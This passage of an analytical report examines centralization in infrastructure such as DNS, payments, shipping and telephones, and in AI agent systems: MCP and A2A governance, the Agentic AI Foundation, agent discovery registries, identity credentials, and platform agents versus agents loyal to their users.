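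Edwards and colleagues describe a wider shift away from single providers. From about 1850 to 1975, governments generally favoured one provider for each service, such as telephones or electricity. The United States, Britain and, to a lesser extent, other countries then increasingly turned to competing suppliers. New information technology helped these suppliers coordinate their operations, balance loads and handle breakdowns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to strengthen headquarters, but computers have also helped separate firms coordinate without a shared headquarters.

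These reversals usually left some part centralized. DNS kept its root, the internet kept its address registries, and Visa's banks built a central computer. Dispersing control can also go badly. Britain privatized its railways in the 1990s, and after four people died in a crash at Hatfield in 2000, the government returned to stricter control. Künneke and colleagues suggest this return may indicate that the reform had neglected a critical function, though they treat such cases as anecdotal.

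Bitcoin has never had a central operator. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland calls it evidence that decentralized control can work in practice, but says its costs may outweigh its benefits in the long run.

The weak claim has more support. Google and Microsoft dominate email, two apps handle most UPI payments, and six pools mine nearly all of Bitcoin's blocks, although all three systems have open protocols or common rules for competing apps. But UPI customers and Bitcoin miners can easily switch to another app or pool. Email is closer to centralization, because people who leave Gmail still need their messages to get through its filters. The evidence is therefore stronger for a tendency towards concentration than for one towards centralization.

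### The limits of five cases

All five infrastructures are famous, and much of the evidence about them comes from the United States. They also depend on one another. Domain names and most modern payments use the internet, which needs electricity. All five succeeded, so the table omits networks that collapsed because nobody coordinated them, or that never grew because a central operator stifled them. Perrow noticed a similar bias in accident inquiries. Investigators blame the faults they find after an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same faults and no accident.

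The definitions also let people choose a convenient answer. Counting delegated functions as central raises the central share of the table from 50% to 73%, while using Bitcoin to represent payments lowers it to about a third. Nottingham accepts that people can disagree in good faith about what is "sufficiently decentralized". The table is therefore more useful for asking why particular functions differ than for measuring how centralized infrastructure is overall.

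### Two outside checks

Container shipping fits most of the predictions. At first, each company used its own boxes. One American line used 33-foot containers, another used 24-foot ones, and a railroad chose a unique container to keep freight off a rival's trains. Historian Marc Levinson's article *Setting the standard* (Australian National Maritime Museum, 2018) describes years of committee meetings that ended in 1966 with standard lengths of 20 and 40 feet. One shipping company also let everyone use its patented corner fittings for free.

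No single body dispatches the world's container ships, but containers need unique identities. Only owner codes registered with the Bureau International des Containers (BIC) are valid in international transport, according to BIC's *The international register of container owner codes*. The market is also concentrated. In 2026, the members of three shipping alliances and the independent carrier MSC controlled 82.9% of global capacity, according to Container News' *Shipping alliances carriers and MSC control almost 83% of market*.

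In 2018, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced TradeLens, a common digital platform for container shipping. They later closed it because, as Maersk put it, "full global industry collaboration has not been achieved". Rivals may have been wary of a platform a competitor had helped develop, much as banks had been wary of Bank of America's control of their card network. Container shipping has continued without TradeLens, so it evidently didn't need that platform.

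The telephone system is a harder test because it did centralize. Bell's main patents expired in the early 1890s. A little over ten years later, independent companies had more than 2 million customers and Bell had about 1.3 million, according to *The Competitive Years*. Bell's parent company, AT&T, bought many of the independents and refused to connect others, which reserved the benefits of its network effect for its own customers. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* reports that the government intervened in 1913 and the Post Office ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918.

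AT&T never fully took over local service. Time reported that it later had about 82% of American telephones, while 1,618 independent companies had the rest. AT&T's dominance of long-distance service ended after an antitrust settlement broke up the company in 1984. Competing carriers then connected calls through common standards, so the earlier monopoly wasn't technically necessary.

Fraud has since made one function, verifying callers' numbers, more centralized. NANC (2018), a council that advises regulators on telephone numbering, cited an estimate that Americans received 2.4 billion automated calls a month in 2016. Many callers displayed false numbers. The federal rule in eCFR's *Caller ID authentication* now requires phone companies to sign the caller's number on calls over internet-based networks. To sign calls, a company must get a token from a single Policy Administrator and use it to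 get a certificate from an approved authority.

In May 2026, the Federal Communications Commission proposed a larger role for the industry body that governs these certificates, according to STI-GA's *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026). Many companies still carry calls, but they now rely on one source for permission to vouch for callers.

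## Who controls the protocols that AI agents use?

Competing telephone companies can connect each other's calls because they follow common standards. Companies that build AI agents have been writing their own standards since late 2024. The two most prominent are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Anyone may use either for free, so control over them depends mostly on who can change the rules.

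### What MCP and A2A do

Before MCP, developers often had to write separate code for each pairing of an agent with a tool, such as a calendar or a database. Connecting 20 agents to 30 tools could take 600 pieces of code, compared with 50 implementations of a common protocol, one for each agent and tool.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a small program that describes the tool and carries out requests. The AI application, called the host in the MCP documentation, runs a separate client for each server it connects to.

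Google published A2A in April 2025 as a protocol for one agent to hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the agent receiving the work as opaque. The delegating agent can see that agent's public description and the progress of the task, but not its tools, memory or plan.

In the boiler example, the tenant's agent might use A2A to reach a heating firm's agent, which in turn uses MCP to reach the firm's booking software:

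1. **Agent card.** The tenant's agent downloads a small file from a standard location on the firm's website. The file lists what the firm's agent can do, how to contact it and how to log in.
2. **Request.** The tenant's agent sends a message asking for a repair this week. The firm's agent opens a task, gives it an identifying number and marks it "working".
3. **Tool list.** The firm's agent requests a list of tools from the booking software's MCP server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. One tool might find free appointments for a given date and postcode.
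4. **Tool call.** The language model behind the firm's agent chooses that tool and fills in the inputs. The server returns two free appointments, on Tuesday and Thursday.
5. **Question.** The firm's agent marks the task "input required" and sends both options. The tenant's agent picks Tuesday.
6. **Result.** The firm's agent calls a second tool to book the appointment. It then attaches a confirmation, which A2A calls an artifact, and marks the task "completed".

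If the firm's agent needs several hours, perhaps because a person has to approve the booking, the tenant's agent can check the task's status from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the firm's agent an address to send them to.

No third party has to carry or approve these messages, so live operation is open to anyone. The two sides need other ways to confirm that the firm is genuine and to pay the deposit. They also need compatible versions of the protocols, both of which have changed quickly. Version 1.0 of A2A came out in March 2026, and Ghumare wrote that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, was now wrong in its details. An agent can support the old and new versions at once, but somebody has to maintain both.

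MCP's July 2026 version also broke compatibility with previous ones. With the earlier versions, large services often had to send all of a client's requests to the same machine or share a record of the conversation across machines. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any machine can now handle any request, which makes a busy server much simpler to run. The people who edit these specifications can therefore add or remove a lot of work for thousands of others.

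### Declared support and measured use

MCP has spread quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. In December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, put the number of published servers at more than 10,000. Some of the difference between the two counts may be growth, but much of it probably comes from different ways of counting.

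Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may download the same kit every time they rebuild a program. Anthropic's statement that millions of people a day use the servers in its directory is better evidence of use, but the directory listed just over 950 servers, a small fraction of the 70,000.

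The evidence for A2A is weaker. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) said in August that more than 150 organizations backed it, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built support for it into their cloud services. But Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* notes that A2A already had more than 150 partners in July 2025, so the figure had barely changed in a year. The August announcement also said A2A was running in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gave no volumes.

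None of these figures measures how many tasks pass between agents with different owners, as in the boiler example. A company can use A2A to connect its own sales and billing agents, and MCP to connect both to its database. The company is still coordinating its own operations, much as Chandler's railroads did. MCP and A2A clearly have wide support, but it is an open question how much agents with different owners use them to deal with each other.

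### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects at the launch. A2A joined the AAIF in August 2026, so the same foundation now houses both protocols.

AAIF members pay for different levels of influence. The top level, platinum, consists of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, gives the price as $350,000. Bucknall and colleagues found that the foundation's charter allows no more than eight platinum members, so another company can join that level only if one leaves or the charter changes.

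Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. Gold members share one seat, and silver and associate members have none. Only platinum members have seats on the technical committee. Two similar foundations within the Linux Foundation, one for cloud software and one for the machine-learning library PyTorch, have no one-seat limit and give lower-paying members more seats.

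The charter also sets a three-year "startup period" in which the platinum members that contributed projects (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) can each veto an amendment to the charter, a new policy, a higher platinum cap or the admission of another project. Bucknall and colleagues didn't find a similar provision in the other two foundations.

Competition among the eight companies offers some protection, since Google and OpenAI have good reason to stop Anthropic from bending the rules in its favour. It protects outsiders much less when all eight want the same thing.

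### MCP's two lead maintainers

The board mainly governs the foundation, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol's specification. Anyone may propose a change, and the core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers.

MCP's lead maintainers hold their positions for life unless they step down, as one of its inventors has done. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Delimarsky, who works for Anthropic, became a lead maintainer in April 2026. Soria Parra helped create MCP.

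Bucknall and colleagues argue that only the two lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol can decide to make the project more accountable. The project's governance rules are slightly less restrictive. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and a branch of the Linux Foundation must approve it. There are six core maintainers besides the two leads, and at least four of those six must agree, whether or not the leads' own votes count. The lead maintainers can therefore prevent any reform but can't impose one alone, although they choose the people who vote on it.

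The rules assign each position to a person rather than a company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project says this is meant to prevent any one organization from capturing it. But Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight platinum companies. One of the lead maintainers also chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it.

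MCP's rule-setting is centralized by Nottingham's definition, because a small group has exclusive control over the official specification. The group can't charge for the protocol or stop people from using it, because the protocol's licence is open. Bucknall and colleagues worry that the protocol's leaders could favour their employers' products, block features that would help competitors or neglect security measures, and that the wider community would have no way to remove those leaders. They don't claim that anybody has abused this control.

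### How the IETF chooses and removes its leaders

Bucknall and colleagues compare this arrangement with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP and many other internet protocols. The IETF has no formal membership, and its working groups decide by rough consensus, which a chair may gauge by asking people in the room to hum.

The IETF fills many of its senior positions through a nominating committee of ten randomly selected volunteers, who serve for a year. People can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings. The leaders the committee appoints mostly serve two-year terms. If 20 qualified participants sign a petition, the IETF forms a randomly selected recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

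The draw makes it hard for any one company to take over. If a company employs a fifth of a large pool of volunteers, it will get two of the ten seats on average, and its chance of getting a majority is less than 1%. But if several large companies together employ most of the volunteers, they will usually get most of the seats.

| Body | Who chooses the leaders | How they can lose their positions |
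|---|---|---|
| IETF | Ten randomly selected participants | Their terms end, or a randomly selected committee removes them |
| Kubernetes, a cloud software project | Active contributors elect seven people | They lose the next election |
| PyTorch | A lead maintainer serves for life | A large majority of core maintainers votes for removal |
| AAIF board | Each platinum member appoints one person, and the gold members share one | The wider community has no procedure for removing them |
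| MCP lead maintainers | The founders held the role first, and succession rules apply when one leaves | They step down |

### Does MCP need strong leaders?

Defenders of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can reply that a young protocol needs coherent direction, which is the reason the project gives for deliberately limiting the number of core maintainers. Design by a large committee can go badly. In the 1980s, two international standards bodies developed a rival to TCP/IP called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), with support from European governments and companies such as IBM. National delegations tried to agree on complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. Their compromises made the standards so complex that different companies' products had trouble working together, and by the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were organizing their work by email that ran over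 TCP/IP.

But OSI lost to a protocol that an open body maintained, so its failure is a better argument for testing standards in working software than for giving anyone lifetime authority. The ARPANET's single-day switch to TCP/IP is a better precedent for strong leadership, because it depended on one agency's power to order everyone to change. Even that would justify having a leader, but not one nobody can remove. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer for life, but its core maintainers can vote to remove that person. And if MCP needs concentrated authority only while it is growing, its rules could specify when that authority ends. The three-year limit in the AAIF charter applies to the founding companies' vetoes, not to MCP's lead maintainers.

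Another reply is that unhappy users can fork MCP, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. The licence allows this, but the new version would start with hardly any servers or agents. Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition is probably infeasible at MCP's present scale, partly because the companies that could support a rival already support MCP through the foundation.

A large company can ignore a protocol change it dislikes or add its own feature, which takes less work than a full fork. Bitcoin's users defeated a plan for larger blocks in 2017 by refusing to run the new software. Google or Microsoft could plausibly do something similar, because tool owners want to reach the agents those companies run. The owner of a little-known tool lacks this influence, and so do people who only use agents. The freedom to fork therefore protects the companies already on the AAIF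 board more than anyone else.

Critics also doubt that the IETF deserves to be a model. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, even though everyone formally participates as an individual. From 2010 to 2019, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the IETF's draft standards, depending on the year. Some critics say its confrontational working style drives away nonprofits.

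These are fair criticisms, but they concern unequal participation, which is a different problem from leaders whom nobody can remove. MCP could have both problems. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend copying the IETF exactly, which would be hard because its random draw needs a large pool of people who already know the work. Kubernetes' elections or PyTorch's removal rule would be easier to adopt.

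### Rival protocols and official standards

MCP and A2A have plenty of company. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists three protocols that share the abbreviation ACP:

- IBM's Agent Communication Protocol connects agents to each other.
- The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to the programs in which people write software.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, is for purchases.

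Other projects include AGNTCY, which began at Cisco and deals with discovery and identity, and the Agent Network Protocol. The proposed Agent Transport Protocol would move agents' messages off HTTP, the web protocol that the others rely on. The analyst David Mooter told Branscombe that organizations were in a "land grab" to establish protocols early.

Many of these protocols do different jobs, so there is less competition than their number suggests. IBM's protocol, one of A2A's more direct rivals, merged into it in August 2025. For connecting agents to tools and to each other, the trend has been towards fewer protocols under one foundation. Discovery is less settled, and Branscombe points out that whoever controls how people find services can influence which ones they find. In the summer of 2026, authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, launched another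 discovery protocol.

Governments and official standards bodies started later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with the stated aims of promoting trusted adoption and cementing American dominance of the technology. It has supported a paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, and a request for comments on their security. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology are also developing standards for agents.

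Bucknall and colleagues warn that formal standards processes could lose to faster industry projects, as OSI's did. They suggest that policymakers accept that important standards may come from outside the official bodies, and they see NIST's work with industry as a step in that direction. Governments could still influence industry's protocols as customers. The American government helped spread encrypted web pages by requiring them on federal sites, and it could likewise require certified MCP servers for critical work once someone defines what certification involves.

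The national efforts could also produce incompatible rules. If, for instance, American and Chinese agents had to follow different identity standards, a company that dealt with both would have to support two systems or use a gateway between them.

### The Interoperable Context group

Even if agents can all use the same tools, people may find it hard to switch agents. An agent that has worked for someone for a year may have learned which suppliers they trust and how they like their emails written. A new agent would have to learn this from scratch. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that large technology companies are racing to rebuild their advantage around this kind of context as AI models become more alike.

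On 7 December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the software company Notion announced a group to make context easier to move. Their open letter, Interoperable Context (2026), says that people should be able to choose new tools "without losing the context we've built". The companies commit to expanding support for common standards by adopting existing ones and developing others together. Their examples of context include documents, instructions and a knowledge base that several agents can share. The letter names MCP as a foundation for this work, but neither Anthropic nor Google was among the four companies listed.

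The letter makes a large exception for some information, which may stay inside one agent or platform. This includes past conversations, an agent's memories of a user and the ways it has adapted to that person, because users as well as companies may want to keep these private. Companies may also need to protect information about their models and systems. A business could therefore move its written instructions to a new agent but lose everything the old agent had learned from working with its staff.

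Privacy is a good reason to stop one company's agent from reading another's memories without permission, but a much weaker reason to stop users from taking their own memories with them when they leave a platform. Moving memories safely would take work, because some are hard to separate from the system that made them and conversations may contain other people's secrets. But platforms also benefit commercially from keeping them. Under the letter's terms, platforms can keep the information that may do most to discourage users from leaving.

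The makers of the note-taking app Obsidian and several other small software projects published a reply under the same title, interoperable.md's *Interoperable Context* (2026). It objects that connecting two apps through a company's proprietary interface is only "permissioned access", because the company can change its terms at any time. The signatories want people to keep their work in ordinary files that any program can open without an account. Obsidian has a commercial interest in this argument, but the distinction matters because a company that can withdraw access to a customer's context has a chokepoint, even if every message its agents send follows an open protocol.

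Plain files work well for notes and instructions but are less obviously suitable for memories. Two agents may store what they have learned in very different forms and would need a common format to exchange it. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has taken up this problem. W3C's *Charter — AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group (v1.0)* (2026) is dated 19 June, almost six months before the four companies published their letter.

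## How do AI agents find and identify one another?

An agent that has learned which heating firms its owner trusts can contact them directly. A new agent, or one with an unfamiliar task, has to deal with agents it doesn't know. Before it hands work to one of them, it needs to know that agent's name, where to reach it, what it can do and who vouches for it.

Answering one of these questions may reveal little about the others. A firm can move its agent to a new server without renaming it, and a fraudster's agent can have a genuine name and a working address. An A2A agent card doesn't help the tenant's agent find a new firm, because the agent can download the card only if it already has the firm's web address.

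### One search under Agentic Resource Discovery

In June 2026, Microsoft, Google and nine other companies announced Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft standard for finding agents and tools. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, a newly installed GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, has only a small set of tools, and an expert user might connect dozens more. Hundreds of thousands of tools exist, too many to describe in a model's prompt, so ARD moves the search to a separate service called a registry.

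Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, describe how this works. In the boiler example, a search would have five steps:

1. **Catalog.** The heating firm puts a file at a standard location on its own website, listing its agents and tools. Nobody has to approve it.
2. **Indexing.** Registries crawl the web for these files, much as search engines crawl pages, and index what they find.
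3. **Search.** The tenant's agent sends a registry a request in plain language, such as "repair a gas boiler this week". It can add filters, for example to see only agents that use A2A. The registry returns matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100.
4. **Checks.** The tenant's agent picks an entry and checks the firm's credentials.
5. **Contact.** The two agents then deal with each other directly through A2A, without the registry.

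The firm's catalog entry has a place for each of the four answers.

| Question | Part of the entry | What the heating firm might write |
|---|---|---|
| What is its name? | Identifier | urn:air:heating.example:bookings |
| Where is it? | Web address | The location of its A2A agent card |
| What can it do? | Description and two to five sample requests | "Fix my boiler", "I have no hot water" |
| Who vouches for it? | Trust record (optional) | Credentials for heating.example and a link to its gas safety licence |

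A registry can also draw on other registries. The tenant's agent chooses whether the registry merges their results with its own, suggests other registries, or searches only its own index. Bu and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants a flight to Tokyo and an expense report. The company's registry finds an internal agent for the expenses and suggests a public registry for the flight.

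### What credentials prove

An agent can prove its identity by signing a message with a secret key. A certificate from a recognized authority confirms which name the key belongs to. Under ARD, the domain in an agent's identifier must match the domain in its credentials. If a stranger lists a tax agent under google.com but has no credentials from google.com, registries and other agents should reject it. Domain names are already unique, so ARD needs no naming authority beyond the DNS root.

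A match proves only that the agent belongs to whoever controls the domain. A fraudster can buy a plausible domain, get a valid certificate for it and advertise boiler repairs. Publishers can attach evidence such as a security audit, and other agents can filter for it, but the filter only finds publishers who claim to have passed an audit, so someone still has to open the document and check who issued it. Bu and colleagues also sensibly forbid agents to treat the relevance score as a safety rating, because an untrustworthy firm can write a good description.

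In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a more centralized system. Most of them work for CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain. In their design, an Agent Root approves registries, the registries enrol agents, and resolvers search the registries' data. Each registry adds its own ending to an agent's existing name, so abc.com's agent might be named abc.com.atiagent.cn.

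Agents can then choose among three levels of checking. The basic level verifies certificates. The middle level adds a log of registrations, which makes it hard to change a record secretly. The top level uses DNSSEC to tie the certificate to the domain name.

The Agent Root can also revoke a compromised registry. This power would help against fraud, but it makes the Agent Root a chokepoint, much as ICANN is for top-level domains. Zhang and colleagues accept that a correctly registered agent may still misuse tools or give unsafe answers.

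### Who controls entry, ranking and removal?

Many groups are working on discovery and identity, though Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between two of the main standards bodies than one might expect. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compared five designs in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, but they weren't neutral, since several worked at Cisco, where AGNTCY began, or at MIT, the home of the NANDA index. The table adds ARD and two DNS-based schemes to those five.

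| Design | Who controls entry | Who ranks the results | Who can remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Its operators, who require a GitHub login and, for names based on a domain, proof of control | The apps that copy its data | Its operators, though copies may remain elsewhere |
| A2A agent cards | Each website's owner | Nobody, as there is no shared index | The website's owner |
| DNS-AID and Agent Name Service | Each domain's owner, plus a registry for Agent Name Service | Nobody, as agents look up a known name | The domain's owner, or whoever runs the domain above it |
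| AGNTCY's directory | The operator of each computer in the network | The computer or agent that runs the search | Each operator, for its own copy |
| NANDA index | The index's operators | The agent that searches | The index's operators, while issuers can withdraw credentials |
| Company directories, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company's administrators | The company or its software supplier | The company's administrators |
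| ARD | Each registry, for its own index | Each registry | Each registry, for its own index |

AGNTCY's directory does the most to avoid a centre. It derives each record's address from a fingerprint of the record's contents, so changing a record changes its address. The participating computers share a table that links each skill, such as translation, to the fingerprints of matching records, and each fingerprint to the servers that hold the record.

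Singh and colleagues argue that this achieves all three goals of Zooko's triangle, because the names are memorable, secure and free of central control. But many agents can have the same skill, so the memorable part describes an agent without uniquely identifying it. The records' signatures also rely on Sigstore, a service that critics regard as partly centralized. AGNTCY's *ai catalog over directory* (2026) announced in June that the directory could supply entries to ARD users, but the directory didn't yet have the ranked search that ARD requires.

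Company directories are centralized by design. Google sells one, called Agent Registry, that lets a business search for agents and tools, lock the versions its agents use, and set rules for outside connections.

The registries in the Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) standard are independent of one another, but a few people control the standard's rules. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* reports that three authors approve all changes and that the project has no foundation or charter. The authors changed the start of every identifier from "urn:ai" to "urn:air", and two early publishers were still using the old form in July. There were no numbered releases to alert the publishers to the change. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) still labelled the standard a proposal in late August.

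### Can agents reuse DNS?

DNS already works on a huge scale, so some researchers want agents to use it instead of new registries. DNS-AID stores an agent's address and other details in DNS records and requires DNSSEC, which few domains use. Agent Name Service also starts with a domain name, but then directs the searching agent to a separate registry. Both need several lookups to find each agent.

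*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all the details needed to discover an agent could fit in one DNS answer. Engineers recommend keeping answers below 1,232 bytes because larger ones are less reliable: they may break into pieces or need a slower connection. Because there was too little data on working agents, the researchers estimated sizes from 119,757 web service addresses and the code of 62,739 MCP servers. They could detect a list of tools in only 13,607 of those servers.

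The estimate allowed 108 bytes for the address, 494 for the names of the agent's tools and 7 for the protocol. Signatures, a certificate fingerprint and standard DNS fields added 417, for a total of 1,026 bytes. Most agents' details would therefore fit, but the longest 1% of tool lists, at about 1,900 characters or more, would not.

The researchers all work for Verisign, which runs .com and would benefit if agents depended on domain names. They didn't time any lookups. Their analysis begins after an agent has chosen whom to contact, so it doesn't cover how the tenant's agent would find the heating firm. A tool's name also often gives only a rough idea of what the tool does.

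Chen (2026), in *AI Tool Discovery at Scale*, tried to put the search for tools into DNS with a scheme called ToolDNS, which sorts tools into categories under the .tools domain. A request for Hong Kong's past weather goes first to the .tools server, where a small language model picks the category weather.tools. A model on that category's server then picks history.weather.tools, whose server returns a list of suitable tools.

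Chen tested ToolDNS on 33,688 tools, using requests that a language model had written. Two levels of categories cut the number of tools to examine by 95%, from about 25,300 to 1,200. In a separate test of more than 13,000 requests, a search took 5.62 milliseconds on average. Chen's simplified versions of two rival systems, which used ordinary web requests, took about 2,040 milliseconds.

The speed comparison is hard to trust. Chen doesn't make clear whether the 5.62 milliseconds include the time the models need to choose categories, and two seconds is very slow for a web request. Zhang and colleagues also tested their prototype with web requests. It answered searches in 25 milliseconds on average and handled more than 29,000 a second, although their equipment and data were different.

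Chen's accuracy test was also easier than real use. Chen counted a result as correct if it came from the same subcategory as the right tool, and had removed 17,282 of the original 54,700 tools because a language model couldn't classify them. A real directory couldn't leave out nearly a third of its tools. ToolDNS would also need control of the .tools domain, where a commercial registry already sells names.

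### Fixed answers or rankings?

ToolDNS is a form of search that uses DNS messages. Whoever runs the .tools server decides which categories exist and which one suits a request. In ordinary DNS, by contrast, the owner of a name sets the answer. If a resolver returns something else, its answer is wrong, and people can switch to a different resolver and reach the same website.

A tenant's request for a good boiler repair firm has no single right answer, so if a registry leaves a firm out or ranks it twentieth, the tenant and the firm may not notice.

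Agents will probably need both lookup and search. Once the tenant's agent has found a reliable firm, it only has to look up the firm's current address and credentials. It needs a ranking when it has no firm in mind. That is also when a new firm has its best chance of winning the customer, so whoever controls the rankings has power mostly over new firms.

That power is greatest if agents accept the first suitable result, as AGNTCY's sample program does. It goes down the list, skips entries it can't verify and uses the first one that works. A more careful agent could search several registries and compare twenty firms, which few people would have the patience to do. But each registry calculates relevance in its own way, so a score of 90 from one isn't necessarily a better match than 80 from another.

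Competing with an established registry should be easier than competing with a web search engine, at least at first. ARD catalogs are small files in predictable places, so a new registry can index them easily. Ranking the entries well is harder. Bu and colleagues suggest that registries could use data on how people use each tool. The most popular registry would have the most data, so a newcomer could index the same catalogs and still return worse results.

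### Will many registries coexist?

ARD's designers don't want a single global registry. InfoQ's *Google and Industry Partners Announce Agentic Resource Discovery Specification for AI Agents* quotes Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, who expects many registries that differ in what they index, whom they serve and how they rank. Microsoft compares ARD to DNS because both let a company combine private entries with public ones, but admits that the comparison is inexact, since DNS doesn't rank anything.

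Microsoft also writes that "whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set". It presents this as an advantage for companies that want to limit their agents to approved tools.

This is a good answer for large companies, which have the staff to choose a registry or run their own. It is less convincing for individuals, who tend to keep the default. People have always been free to use different search engines, yet Google came to dominate. In 2024 an American judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. Under ARD, the designer of an AI app decides where it searches, according to the official introduction to the *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*.

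Hardly any agents use a registry yet, so there is little evidence about which ones they use by default. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) checked 37,751 domains in July and found nine organizations with an ARD catalog. Only two of the eleven companies behind ARD had published one on any of the 127 domains tested. Four registries were running, and the only other registries they suggested belonged to the same operators. No AI app searched any of the four unless a developer had connected it. A2A agent cards are more common. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers, but only 258 of them follow the standard correctly.

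GitHub, which Microsoft owns, may be closest to having a default. Its Agent Finder lets Copilot search either GitHub's curated catalog or a customer's private registry during a task. Customers who don't set up a private registry will presumably rely on GitHub's choices. Other agents may search the web. dri.es' *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* predicts that an agent asked about the future of Drupal, a program for building websites, would probably search Google and might not check Drupal's site.

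Google is also encouraging websites to publish catalogs. *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reports that in September Google added an ARD check to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites, and that the check is due to appear in Chrome's developer tools. Chrome's warnings about unencrypted pages helped spread HTTPS in a similar way. If the check leads more sites to publish catalogs, new registries will have more to index, but those registries will still need AI apps to search them.

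## Who decides what an AI agent may access and pay for?

A registry can help an agent find a shop, but the shop may still refuse to serve it. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks a personal agent to buy an electric heater for up to $60. The agent compares heaters on several websites, picks one and pays with the tenant's card. At least four parties besides the tenant can stop the purchase.

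| Party | How it can refuse | What the tenant can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the agent | It keeps its agent away from certain shops or goods | Switch to another agent, which has to learn the tenant's preferences again |
| The network that screens the shop's web traffic | It treats the agent as an unwanted bot | Visit the shop in person or without the agent |
| The shop | It bans agents in its terms of service, blocks them or cancels the order | Buy from another shop |
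| The card network or the tenant's bank | It declines the payment | Use another card or another way to pay |

These refusals do little harm if the tenant can buy the same heater from another shop. They matter more when one company serves much of the market or when thousands of shops rely on the same list of approved agents.

### Muse and Dots

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them use Muse regularly or let it buy things.

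The same month, OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for customers on its more expensive plans. It opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user connects.

In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, said that a year earlier he and others in the industry had expected shopping by agents to grow out of protocols such as MCP, which take some technical skill to use. He said it took off instead when Meta and OpenAI offered agents that anyone could use. If he is right, most people will use the open protocols through a few companies' products, much as most Indians use the UPI payment system through two apps.

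### The case for agents loyal to their users

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its interests may differ from those of a tenant who wants a cheap heater. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) compares intermediaries who represent one side, as a lawyer does, with those who go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. It describes today's large platforms as intermediaries that serve themselves and set the terms on which the two sides can meet.

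They call an agent that extends this role a platform agent. It might favour heaters from companies that pay for advertising, and a tenant who no longer visits shops would have little chance to notice. It would also collect as much information about its users as a close friend has, which would make manipulation more effective and switching harder.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to prevail by default. The big platforms already have users, data and money, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Muse's quick start fits this prediction. Dots fit it too, because Kapoor and colleagues count OpenAI among the companies that want to become platforms.

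Their alternative is an agent advocate, which acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare shops without exposing the user to tracking, and switch matchmaking services if one behaved badly. To make such agents possible, they want governments to provide public computing power and capable AI models that no platform owns. They also want open standards and competition rules that could stop platforms from blocking agents.

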